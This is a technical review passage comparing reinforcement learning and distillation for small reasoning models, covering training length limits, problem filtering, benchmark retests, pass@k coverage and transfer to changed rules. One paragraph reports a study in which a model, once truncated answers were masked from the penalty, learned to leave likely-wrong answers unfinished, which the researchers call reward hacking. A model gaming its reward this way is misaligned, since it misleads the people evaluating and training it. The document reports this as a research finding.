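Light-R1, another model built on the 7-billion-parameter student, often appears in lists of RL models with a score of 59.1 on AIME 2024, but it may not belong there. *Light-R1* (2025) credits a set of 3,000 examples with improving R1's students, and describes RL as a separate experiment on a model that the team had already fine-tuned in several stages. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a survey by Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), these examples are R1's traces for problems that its 32-billion-parameter student usually failed. Light-R1's 3.6-point gain over the original student therefore probably comes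 from more distillation.

### DeepScaleR's growing length limit

Luo and colleagues collected about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, including AIME problems from 1984 to 2023. They used a Google model to extract answers from published solutions, removed duplicates, checked for overlap with the tests, and dropped problems that a program could not grade. They then ran GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. The model card, *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, divides the run into three stages, each with a higher limit on the length of an answer:

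| Length limit (tokens) | Training steps | Answers per step | GPUs | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,040 | 1,024 | 8 | 22.9 → 33 |
| 16,000 | 480 | 2,048 | 32 | 33 → 38 |
| 24,000 | under 200 | 2,048 | 32 | 38 → 43 |

(The card gives both 38 and 43 as the score after the second stage. A later card from the same project, *DeepCoder 14B Preview*, confirms 38.)

The DeepScaleR run generated a little over two million answers and took 3,800 hours on Nvidia A100 GPUs, which Luo and colleagues price at $4,500. They estimate that repeating DeepSeek's RL procedure, with about 8,000 steps and a limit of at least 32,000 tokens, would take at least 70,000 GPU-hours even for a model this small. They did not run that version, and their cost figure for DeepScaleR excludes training R1 and distilling the student.

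The first stage raised the student's score by about 4 points from its usual 28.8. The gain looks like about 10 points when measured from the stage's starting score of 22.9, but that score was presumably low because the 8,000-token limit cut off some of the student's answers during testing as well as training.

He and colleagues used a similar schedule for Skywork-OR1-Math-7B and tracked what happened to its answers. At first, about 40% of them hit the 8,000-token limit. An answer that is cut off scores zero even if the reasoning was sound, so the expected reward on a problem is a product of two probabilities:

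$$P(\text{answer finishes}) \times P(\text{answer is correct} \mid \text{it finishes}).$$

Over the first 100 steps, the reward rose mainly because more answers finished within the limit. The accuracy of the finished answers fell sharply and only later began to recover slightly. The drop may be less alarming than it sounds, because the additional answers that finished were probably on harder problems.

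Training with a short token limit in the first stage cut the model's average answer on AIME 2024 from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, while accuracy stayed about the same. Both the original student and the trained model were allowed 32,000 tokens in this comparison. When the researchers raised the training limit to 16,000 and then 32,000 tokens, answers grew longer again and accuracy rose, so most of the improvement in problem-solving came after the first stage. In a separate test, starting with a 16,000-token limit led to the same accuracy, about 60 on AIME 2024, but took roughly 100 hours longer over 1,000 steps.

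He and colleagues also tried leaving answers cut off by the length limit out of the calculation, since penalising them may seem unfair. The finished answers became more accurate, but a growing share of answers never finished, and the model's score with a 32,000-token limit did not improve. They regard this as a form of reward hacking, because the model could avoid a penalty on problems it was likely to get wrong by not finishing them.

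A higher token limit has helped in other runs. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's accuracy and answer length both jumped when DeepSeek doubled its limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. In programming, the 14-billion-parameter DeepCoder went from 54% to 58% on LiveCodeBench as its training limit rose from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. *DeepCoder 14B Preview* reports that the finished model scores 60.6% with a limit of 64,000 tokens but only 45.6% with a limit of 16,000. A test with a low limit could therefore miss most of the improvement from RL.

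### Matching the problems to the student

Because GRPO learns only from problems that a student sometimes solves, a stronger student needs a harder collection. He and colleagues gathered about 105,000 mathematics problems and 13,700 programming problems, and had each student attempt every mathematics problem 16 times:

| Student | Never solved | Always solved | Kept for RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 21.4% | 32.4% | 46.2% |
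| 32B | 20.7% | 42.0% | 37.3% |

At the start of each later stage, they also dropped problems that the model had answered correctly every time in the stage before.

Without such matching, training may not improve the model. DeepScaleR's training problems had worked well for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but when He and colleagues used them to train an early version of their 32-billion-parameter model, its AIME 2024 score rose slightly, dropped sharply after 300 steps, and ended where it had started. Adding hard problems whose listed answers might be wrong did less damage. It slowed early progress a little but made almost no difference over the first 900 steps.

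Some of the problems that passed the difficulty filter made no sense. The full text of one was "Which number is greater than 0.7", yet the student had given the listed answer at least once in 16 attempts. He and colleagues suspect that the student had trained on similar problems or that the answers were easy to guess. They used two language models to vote on the quality of every problem and removed between 1,000 and 2,000 problems.

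A run can also stall because the model stops trying different approaches, since GRPO needs some variety among the answers it compares. Researchers monitor this through entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and near zero when it almost always picks the same one. When He and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6, entropy either started very low or fell almost to zero within about 100 steps, and learning slowed and then stopped. Their final recipe uses a temperature of 1.0 and adds a reward for variety whenever entropy falls below a target. It also omits GRPO's KL penalty, which they found held back later gains.

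### A run on four GPUs

Dang and Ngo (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*, tested how much RL could do for R1's smallest student on a very small budget. They used four GPUs for 24 hours, at a cost of about $42, and generated six answers per problem. They ran three experiments and kept an early checkpoint from each:

| Model | Training problems | Length limit (tokens) | Checkpoint | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
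|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1's 1.5B student | – | – | – | 62.9 | 28.8 |
| Open-RS1 | 18,615, mostly hard | 4,096 | step 100 | 70.0 | 30.0 |
| Open-RS2 | 7,000, easy and hard | 3,584 | step 50 | 80.0 | 30.0 |
| Open-RS3 | the same 7,000 | 3,584 | step 50 | 72.5 | 46.7 |

Open-RS3 also received a larger reward for shorter correct answers. It scored 46.7 on AIME 2024, which would put it ahead of DeepScaleR at about a hundredth of the cost.

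All three runs became unstable as training continued. In the first, the AMC score fell below 60 after 200 steps, lower than before training, and some output became unreadable or switched out of English. The second declined after 150 to 200 steps. For the third, Dang and Ngo told the model to reply only in English, but it was mixing languages again after 200 steps. They attribute the instability partly to the student's multilingual starting model and partly to the length limit. The limit was tight, since R1's students average more than 10,000 tokens per answer on AIME, and unlike the Berkeley and Skywork teams, Dang and Ngo never raised the limit.

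Open-RS3's AIME score of 46.7 was already a little suspicious. The model solved 14 of the 30 problems, while its two sister models solved nine each, but it did worse than Open-RS2 on the other two competition tests, MATH-500 and AMC. One lucky run on AIME would explain this pattern.

### What survived retesting

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested many of these models, with ten runs on each AIME, and published the results in April 2025. Those results are the main reason to doubt that RL adds much to a distilled student.

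| Model | AIME 2024, as first reported | AIME 2024, retested | AIME 2025, retested |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's 1.5B student | 28.9 | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 24.7 |
| STILL-3 | 32.5 | 34.7 | 24.0 |
| FastCuRL | – | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 30.3 |
| R1's 7B student | 55.5 | 52.3 | 39.0 |
| Light-R1 7B | 59.1 | 53.0 | 41.0 |

(STILL-3 and FastCuRL are two more RL models trained from the 1.5-billion-parameter student.)

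Open-RS3's gain of almost 18 points shrank to 1.0, well within the noise. DeepScaleR kept 8.3 points of its 14.3-point gain on AIME 2024 and gained 8.0 on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues call it the only one of these models with robust, significant improvements across the tests, and conclude that the field still lacked a reliable, scalable recipe for RL. They also suspect overfitting, because several models improved much less on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024.

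Low baselines account for some of the lost gains. Dang and Ngo measured progress on AMC 2023 from a published score of 62.9 for the original student, but the student scored 71.5 in the retest. Open-RS2 scored 73.0 in the retest, so its apparent gain fell from 17 points to 1.5. DeepScaleR's gain on the same test fell from 10.7 points to 4.7.

The verdict is a little harsh on two of the models, FastCuRL and STILL-3. Hochlehnert and colleagues point out that the improvements on AIME 2024 fall within the range of the original student's own runs, but an average of ten runs varies much less than a single run. The standard deviations they report put FastCuRL's gain of 7.6 points at more than three times its standard error and STILL-3's gain of 6.0 at more than twice, so neither is likely to be sampling noise alone. On AIME 2025, however, STILL-3's gain is only 1.7 points, which could easily be chance.

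Skywork-OR1 and AceReason-Nemotron came out a month later, too late for the retest, and their gains are much larger. Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model improved by 14.7 points on AIME 2024 and 15.4 on AIME 2025, so there is no sign of the fading that suggested overfitting. A low baseline cannot explain these gains, since the retest scores for the original student are within about 3 points of the baseline scores He and colleagues used. Sampling noise cannot explain them either. In the retest, the original student's AIME 2024 score had a standard deviation of 6.3 points between runs, so an average of 32 attempts should have a standard error of about 1.1. The 14.7-point gain is roughly nine times the standard error of the difference between two such averages.

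These are still the developers' own measurements. He and colleagues released the 32-billion-parameter model from step 1,000 of a run that went on to step 1,130, and if they chose that step by its AIME scores, the results are slightly inflated. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* provides some independent support. One of its teachers appears to be a Skywork-OR1 model, which averaged 71.1 over three competitions with 256 attempts per problem, compared with 62.0 for what appears to be R1's original 7-billion-parameter student. The average rose by 9.1 points even though the original student had little room to improve on one of the competitions, AMC 2023, where it scored 91.5 in the retest.

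The results of the small and large runs are therefore compatible. Fifty steps with a limit of 3,584 tokens produced almost no measurable improvement in a student, while thousands of GPU-hours with a rising limit produced a considerable one. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B trained for 2,160 steps on about 9 million answers, which is more answers than DeepSeek generated for R1-Zero.

### A search model trained both ways

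All of these models were trained on mathematics or code. Ye, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *OPDSearch+*, tested the same sequence on answering factual questions with a search engine. Their student, the 3-billion-parameter base model Qwen2.5-3B, writes a query, reads the three best passages from Wikipedia, and then searches again or answers. They first used on-policy distillation, in which the student ran its own searches and the teacher was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a chat model with no special training in search. They then ran GRPO with a reward mainly for giving exactly the right answer.

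| Model | Exact answers, average of seven tests |
|---|---|
| 14B teacher | 39.9% |
| 3B student, RL only | 35.2% |
| 3B student, distillation only | 36.6% |
| 3B student, both at once | 36.6% |
| 3B student, distillation then RL | 44.0% |

Distillation followed by RL raised the student's score to 4 points above its teacher's, while either method alone left it below the teacher. Running both at once was no better than distillation alone, which Ye and colleagues attribute to interference between the two goals.

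Distilling the student before RL raised its average final score from 23.1% to 38.1% on questions that require combining several facts, but only from 51.4% to 52.0% on questions that need one fact. Ye and colleagues suggest that the teacher could already break a complex question into smaller searches, while a small model trained by RL alone has to find that strategy by chance before the reward can reinforce it. Distillation has the same advantage on hard mathematics problems.

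The size of the advantage is less certain. One of the seven tests, Bamboogle, has only 125 questions and accounts for almost half the lead over RL alone. Without it, the lead falls from 8.8 points to 5.6. RL training was also fragile, and the researchers ran the final stage until it collapsed.

### Does the better student stay ahead?

If RL brought every student to the same level, developers could save money by distilling less carefully. Ye and colleagues distilled the same 3-billion-parameter model in three ways and gave each version RL:

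| Distillation | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| On finished answers from the 14B teacher | 32.6% | 41.9% |
| On the student's own searches, 7B teacher | 33.1% | 42.1% |
| On the student's own searches, 14B teacher | 36.6% | 44.0% |

In this experiment, RL roughly halved the lead that distillation had given the best student over the weakest, from about 4 points to about 2. The other two students were so close both before and after RL that their order means little.

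However, a student's score before RL does not always predict how well it will do after RL. Of Zhao and colleagues' two 0.6-billion-parameter students, the one that scored lower on MATH-500 before RL scored higher afterward. Zhuang and colleagues' half-billion-parameter model did better with RL alone than with distillation on short arithmetic solutions followed by RL.

How much a student gains from RL also seems to depend on the kind of reasoning it copied. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) finds that RL improves a student more easily after fine-tuning on long reasoning traces than on short ones. On TheoremQA, a test unlike the training data, RL raised the accuracy of a Llama-3.1-8B student trained on long traces by a relative 20% or so, but did not change the accuracy of one trained on short traces. RL also brought no significant improvement when the long traces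 were assembled by prompting a model for one reasoning step at a time. The traces had to come from a model that reasoned at length without such prompting.

Variety in the student's outputs may help explain these differences. The distilled search model entered RL with an entropy of 1.35, compared with 0.82 for the base model, so its behaviour was more varied. He and colleagues found that runs in which entropy fell faster generally ended with lower test scores. The loss used in distillation can also affect entropy, and Ye and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues' work as evidence that the wrong loss lets entropy collapse on long answers. A student whose entropy had collapsed could still score well by repeating one reliable approach, but RL would have little to select from. Testing this directly would require applying RL to students with the same score but different entropy.

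## Which problems a model can solve in many attempts

RL can raise a model's pass@1 by making it more reliable on problems it already solved some of the time, or by enabling it to solve problems it almost never solved before. Researchers try to separate these effects by giving each model hundreds or thousands of attempts at every problem and counting the problems it solves at least once. In most such tests, distilled students solve more problems than the model they started from, while RL-trained models solve about as many or slightly fewer.

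### How accuracy can rise while coverage falls

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model's score on a test is the average over all the problems. When $k$ is large, this average is close to the share of problems that the model solves at least occasionally, or its coverage. Training can raise accuracy and lower coverage at the same time, as in this example with two problems:

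| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on problem A | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Success rate on problem B | 0.05 | 0 |
| Average pass@1 | 0.275 | 0.475 |
| Average pass@64 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

Before training, the model had a 96% chance of solving problem B at least once in 64 attempts. After training, it never solved B, but its accuracy rose by 20 points because it did so much better on A.

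To estimate pass@k, researchers usually generate $n$ answers, where $n$ is at least $k$, and count the number $c$ that are correct. The estimate is the chance that $k$ answers picked at random from the $n$ include a correct one:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

A model that fails a problem 256 times in a row may still be able to solve it, because those failures show only that its success rate is below about 1.2%, with 95% confidence. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines expansion strictly, as solving a problem that the base model could not solve with any number of attempts. But a language model normally gives every possible answer some tiny probability, so in practice researchers can only compare coverage at a stated number of attempts, $k$.

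### Base models catch up with RL

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by direct RL. It tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on six mathematics tests, with up to 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL models were ahead on the first attempt, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The same pattern appeared in programming and in mathematics problems with images.

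On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In the range of LiveCodeBench programming problems for which Yue and colleagues list results, an RL model solved one problem that its base model did not, and failed to solve four that its base model did.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO and measured coverage as training went on. Omni-MATH is a set of olympiad-level problems.

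| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 steps, when coverage barely changed. Over the next 300 steps, Omni-MATH accuracy rose by only 3.2 points and coverage fell by 4.4. In short runs, three of the six RL algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared matched or slightly exceeded the base model on Omni-MATH at high $k$. Their claim that base models consistently surpass RL models at high $k$ is therefore too strong for short runs.

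The 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored well above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every $k$, including the high values at which base models overtake their RL versions. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can bring in new ways of reasoning from the teacher, while current RL stays within the limits of the base model. *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (2025) also reports that distillation substantially raised a small Microsoft model's pass@k, and the Qwen team found that on-policy distillation raised Qwen3-8B's pass@64 but RL did not.

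### Why RL neglects the hardest problems

In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) generated 256 answers per problem with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and with Oat-Zero, a public model that another team had trained from it using a variant of GRPO. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 60.6% to 74.2%, but pass@256 fell from 97.2% to 97.0%, a difference of one problem. A 3-billion-parameter model they trained themselves gained 8.7 points in accuracy, while its pass@256 stayed at 95.8%.

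On the MATH training set, the gain from RL varied with how many of the base model's 256 answers to a problem were correct. RL raised the success rate by 36.6 points on problems the base model had solved 65 to 128 times and by 24.7 points on those it had solved 17 to 64 times. The rate rose by only 0.6 points on problems it had solved one to four times and by 0.5 points on those it had never solved.

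This pattern arises because GRPO learns only from groups that mix right and wrong answers. If a model solves a problem 4 times in 256, a group of eight attempts has only a 12% chance of containing a correct answer, compared with about 98% if it solves the problem 100 times. Nearly all the updates therefore come from the easier problems. Kim and colleagues argue that these updates can also make correct answers to the hardest problems less likely, especially in a small model, so that RL improves performance on easier problems but worsens it on hard ones.

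Their evidence for neglect is stronger than their evidence for harm. The RL model never solved three of the 18 MATH-500 problems that the base model solved one to four times. But an unchanged model could also miss three by chance, since a problem with a true success rate of 1 in 256 has a 37% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts. RL also had little room to expand coverage on MATH-500, because the base model left only 14 problems unsolved.

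*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tests more directly whether RL reduces the set of problems a model can solve, using 3,000 problems and several random seeds. After ordinary GRPO, the model could no longer solve problems that the base model had solved only rarely. A modified version of GRPO preserved this ability by keeping the model close to the base model on those problems and applying RL only where the base model had produced enough correct answers.

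### Copying an RL model of the same size

Kim and colleagues also used distillation to study what RL had changed. They fine-tuned the base model on up to eight of its own correct answers to each MATH training problem. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on the RL model's answers.

| Starting model | Source of the answers copied | MATH-500, 1.5B | MATH-500, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | – | 62.6 | 54.9 |
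| Base | itself | 63.4 | 58.7 |
| Base | the RL model | 74.2 | 64.5 |
| RL | – | 74.8 | 63.6 |
| RL | itself | 74.4 | 64.4 |

(The smaller base model scores 62.6 in this experiment and 60.6 in the earlier one; the paper does not explain the difference.)

The 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 0.6 points below its RL teacher, and the 3-billion-parameter student scored 0.9 points above its own. A student can therefore recover nearly all of its teacher's accuracy when the two have the same size and starting point, at least on familiar kinds of problems. This fits Redwood Research's expectation for distillation between models of similar size, and it suggests that most of the gap between R1 and its students comes from differences in size, pretraining or data rather than from distillation itself. Kim and colleagues do not report pass@256 for these students, so it is unclear whether they also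 matched the teacher's coverage.

Training the smaller base model on its own correct answers raised its accuracy by 10.7 points on the training problems but only 0.8 points on MATH-500. RL therefore does more than select correct answers that the base model already produces. Kim and colleagues conclude that the RL model writes better answers, of a kind the base model did not produce.

That seems to contradict Yue and colleagues, who found that a base model assigned high probability to its RL version's answers. However, they checked only two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model. The two results may also be compatible, because a base model might be able to write each of the RL model's answers but do so too rarely for its own correct answers to make good training material. It is not obvious from length or wording why the RL model's answers are better. They were no longer than the base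 model's and contained fewer words such as "wait", unlike the increasingly long and reflective answers of R1-Zero.

### Does distillation have to bring new knowledge?

A teacher's answers contain both a way of reasoning and facts or techniques that the student may not know. To separate the two, Kim and colleagues trained a "reasoning-only" student from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They used QwQ-32B's correct answers only for problems that the base model had solved at least once in 256 attempts. They reasoned that these answers should contain no knowledge new to the student.

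The reasoning-only student improved from about 60% to 68% on MATH-500. On AIME 2025 it was ahead of the base model at low $k$, but the base model overtook it as $k$ increased. R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student, which has the same base, stayed ahead of the base model throughout. Its pass@256 was 70.0%, while the base model scored 56.7% with both 256 and 512 attempts. Of the 34 hard MATH-500 problems that the base model had solved 5 to 16 times, the reasoning-only student did worse on ten, while R1's student did not fall into a lower solve-count group on any.

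Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation widens coverage only when it introduces new knowledge, but their experiment does not cleanly isolate the effect of new knowledge. The base model could solve about 97% of the training problems in 256 attempts, so excluding the rest removed only about 200 of 7,500. The reasoning-only student trained on nearly the whole MATH set, with at most 30,000 answers. R1's student trained on 800,000 answers from a different teacher, covering a much wider range of subjects. More data, harder problems or a better teacher could each explain the difference in coverage. A stronger test would give two students the same number of answers from the same teacher, with only one student receiving solutions to problems it could not already solve.

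A comparison with matched training problems does support the broader contrast between copying and RL. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a collection called DeepMath-103K, once by SFT and once with DAPO, the RL method behind DAPO-32B. These are the pass@256 scores on five of their six tests:

| Test | Base | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 56.7 |
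| AMC 2023 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.5 |
| MATH-500 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 95.2 |
| Minerva | 63.2 | 66.9 | 55.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.2 | 81.8 | 72.9 |

RL was still better on several tests when the models had few attempts. On Minerva, RL scored 40.8% on the first attempt and SFT scored 36.0%, but with 256 attempts RL trailed by almost 12 points.

RL seems especially unlikely to teach a model new facts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tested models on factual questions before and after RL. The RL versions had a clear lead with up to 64 attempts, but the lead narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256. The paper concludes that RL mainly makes it easier for a model to retrieve facts it already holds.

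### ProRL's longer training

The best-known reply to Yue and colleagues is ProRL (2025), a method developed at Nvidia for much longer RL runs. Its developers suggested that earlier experiments had covered too few subjects and stopped before the models could explore. ProRL, like DeepScaleR, starts from R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student. To keep the model's answers from becoming too uniform, it uses a KL penalty and periodically replaces the reference copy used to calculate it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) summarises the results as a lasting expansion of coverage on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar puzzles, with plateaus on others.

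Wu and colleagues retested ProRL's models with up to 8,192 attempts per mathematics problem and up to 16,384 on a collection of logic puzzles. Four of them had also worked on ProRL, so this is not an independent test, but the results are less favourable than ProRL's own. The table compares each RL model with the student it started from:

| RL model | Solved before and after RL | Newly solved | No longer solved |
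|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |

Some of these changes are due to chance, because a model may solve a very hard problem in one set of attempts and miss it in the next. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, and all four models lost at least twice as many problems as they gained. The losses are proportionally small. Version 2 of ProRL still solved 93% of the problems that the original student could solve.

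ProRL's gains were mostly outside mathematics, which accounted for 9 of version 2's 48 newly solved problems. On a few puzzle types, version 1 stayed ahead of the original student at the highest number of attempts tested. In many other cases, RL mainly made success much more reliable. On one hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the original student, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% on the first attempt and the original student 4%, but after 1,024 attempts ProRL had solved 30% and the original student 40%.

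### When RL can reach new problems

Later experiments help explain why ProRL found gains that other studies missed. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models of 100 million parameters entirely on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. They then applied GRPO to problems of various lengths and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

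RL improved pass@1 but not pass@128 on problems of the lengths used in pretraining. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 points when the RL problems needed 11 to 14 operations. Those problems were just beyond the pretraining range, but the base model could still solve some of them. RL on problems that were too easy or too hard mostly improved skills the model already had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that a model needs some outside help before RL can teach it to solve problems on which all its attempts fail.

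Even when RL teaches a model to solve new problems, losses on other problems can hide the gain. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that once a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is almost 1, so further training on that problem may improve accuracy but can hardly improve coverage. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over the MATH training set. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average accuracy on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

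Chen and colleagues also found that, early in training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number that it had solved before. Those gains alone are weak evidence, since a problem with a constant success rate of 0.3% has about an even chance of being solved in 256 attempts. Their second experiment provides stronger evidence. They updated the model only on problems where all eight of its attempts had failed, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. GRPO would provide no training signal from eight failed attempts, but here each wrong answer earned a reward of −1, so training made those answers less likely and others more likely.

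*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that training on hard problems expanded language models' coverage the most, but that prolonged training on them could make a model forget easier ones. The paper reproduces this with a small image classifier that had seen some handwritten digits much more often than others. Training it with GRPO on the rare digits first raised pass@k, then lowered it as the classifier forgot the common ones. A model has less to forget in an unfamiliar subject, so the gains are easier to see. That would explain why ProRL's new solutions were mostly outside mathematics, the subject its starting model knew best.

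The 2026 results weaken the claim that a model trained with RL can never solve problems its base model can't, but they support the observation that standard RL usually does not increase how many problems a model can solve given many attempts.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

High-$k$ tests also reward lucky guesses. An AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of guessing correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts. A base model that produces many different answers could gain more from this than an RL model that keeps giving the same answer.

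Yue and colleagues tried to rule out guessing. They removed the AIME 2024 problems that Qwen2.5-7B could occasionally answer without any working, which left 18 of the 30, and the curves still showed a similar pattern. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest remaining problems. The base model had at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge, and the RL model to four. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one for 24 of 25 problems and the RL model for 23. The base model's successes were therefore not all guesses, though the samples are small.

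Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked reasoning on a larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* and came to the opposite conclusion about AIME. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-32B, using DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter student of R1-0528 to judge each solution several times. When they graded only the final answer, the base model caught up as usual. When they also required sound reasoning, DAPO-32B stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $k$ up to 1,024. It had little advantage on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and none on Minerva.

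They also explain why RL can improve reasoning even though it rewards only answers. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability $\alpha$ and flawed reasoning with a lower probability $\beta$. If a share $s$ of the model's answers is soundly reasoned, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, then in a large group the average GRPO advantages are

$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-s)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{flawed: } \frac{-s(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

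Training therefore favours sound reasoning on average, but it still rewards any flawed solution that reaches the correct answer. In Wen and colleagues' run, the model learned to answer most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those correct responses still contained flawed reasoning.

Guessing cannot explain the whole dispute, because base models also overtake RL models in programming, where passing every test case by luck is very unlikely. Wen and colleagues' automatic judge also makes mistakes, although they checked some of its decisions by hand. Small tests add further uncertainty. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes from one run that RL lets a model solve essentially no new problems, because pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%, which would be a difference of one problem on a 30-problem test.

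Coverage is also a poor measure of how useful a model is in practice. A user with 256 different answers still has to identify the right one, which is easy if a program can check them but hard otherwise. Without a checker, the user can take the most common answer. RL raised the accuracy of Kim and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model under this method from 72.0% to 80.8% on MATH-500, even though its coverage did not increase.

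## Transfer to tasks outside the training data

The tests so far mostly used problems similar to the models' training data. Training on mathematics can also change how well a model writes code or follows instructions. Early comparisons found that gains from RL carried over to other tasks, while SFT made models worse at them. Later work attributed much of the difference to short training, unvaried prompts and answers written by another model, all of which developers can change.

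### A card game and a navigation task

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning by training Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and testing it under changed rules. In the card game, the model combines four cards with arithmetic to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through city streets. It moved by compass direction in training but had to use relative directions such as "slightly left" in the test. The prompt always included the current rules. Both methods started from the same lightly fine-tuned checkpoint and used equal compute.

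| Task under the new rules | Starting checkpoint | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

(Card-game scores are the percentage of hands solved, and navigation scores the percentage of correct steps.)

In every row, SFT lowered the score by more than RL raised it. RL raised scores more when only the images changed. After training on black cards, RL raised the score on red cards from 23.6 to 41.2, while SFT lowered it to 13.7. After training on routes in New York, RL raised the score in other cities from 16.7 to 77.8, while SFT lowered it to 11.1.

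RL still needed SFT first. When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the base model in the card game, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling answers from which the checker could not extract a result. Once too much SFT had overfitted a checkpoint to the old rules, RL could not restore its performance under the new ones. RL's advantage also depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from the checker. RL added 6.0 points under the new rules with up to ten rounds of checking, but 0.5 with one round and the same compute.

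### Why SFT failed when the rules changed

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card game and added Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on puzzles with moves called up, down, left and right. When they renamed the moves in the prompt, the model solved none of the puzzles. When the prompt gave the new names but the checker accepted only the old ones, the model solved 93%. It could still solve the puzzles, but it had learned to ignore the move names in the prompt because they never changed in training.

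The researchers tried two remedies, varying the instructions (for instance, by using random words for the four moves in each example) and replacing bare answers with reasoning traces.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Sokoban, renamed moves | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, J/Q/K as 11/12/13 | Cards, five per hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 0 | 19 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT on answers, varied instructions | 88 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
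| SFT on traces | 58 | 28 | 86 | 26 |
| SFT on traces, varied instructions | 98 | 40 | 89 | 29 |
| RL | 67 | 10 | 80 | 22 |

(Percentages solved. The first column averages three sets of new names.)

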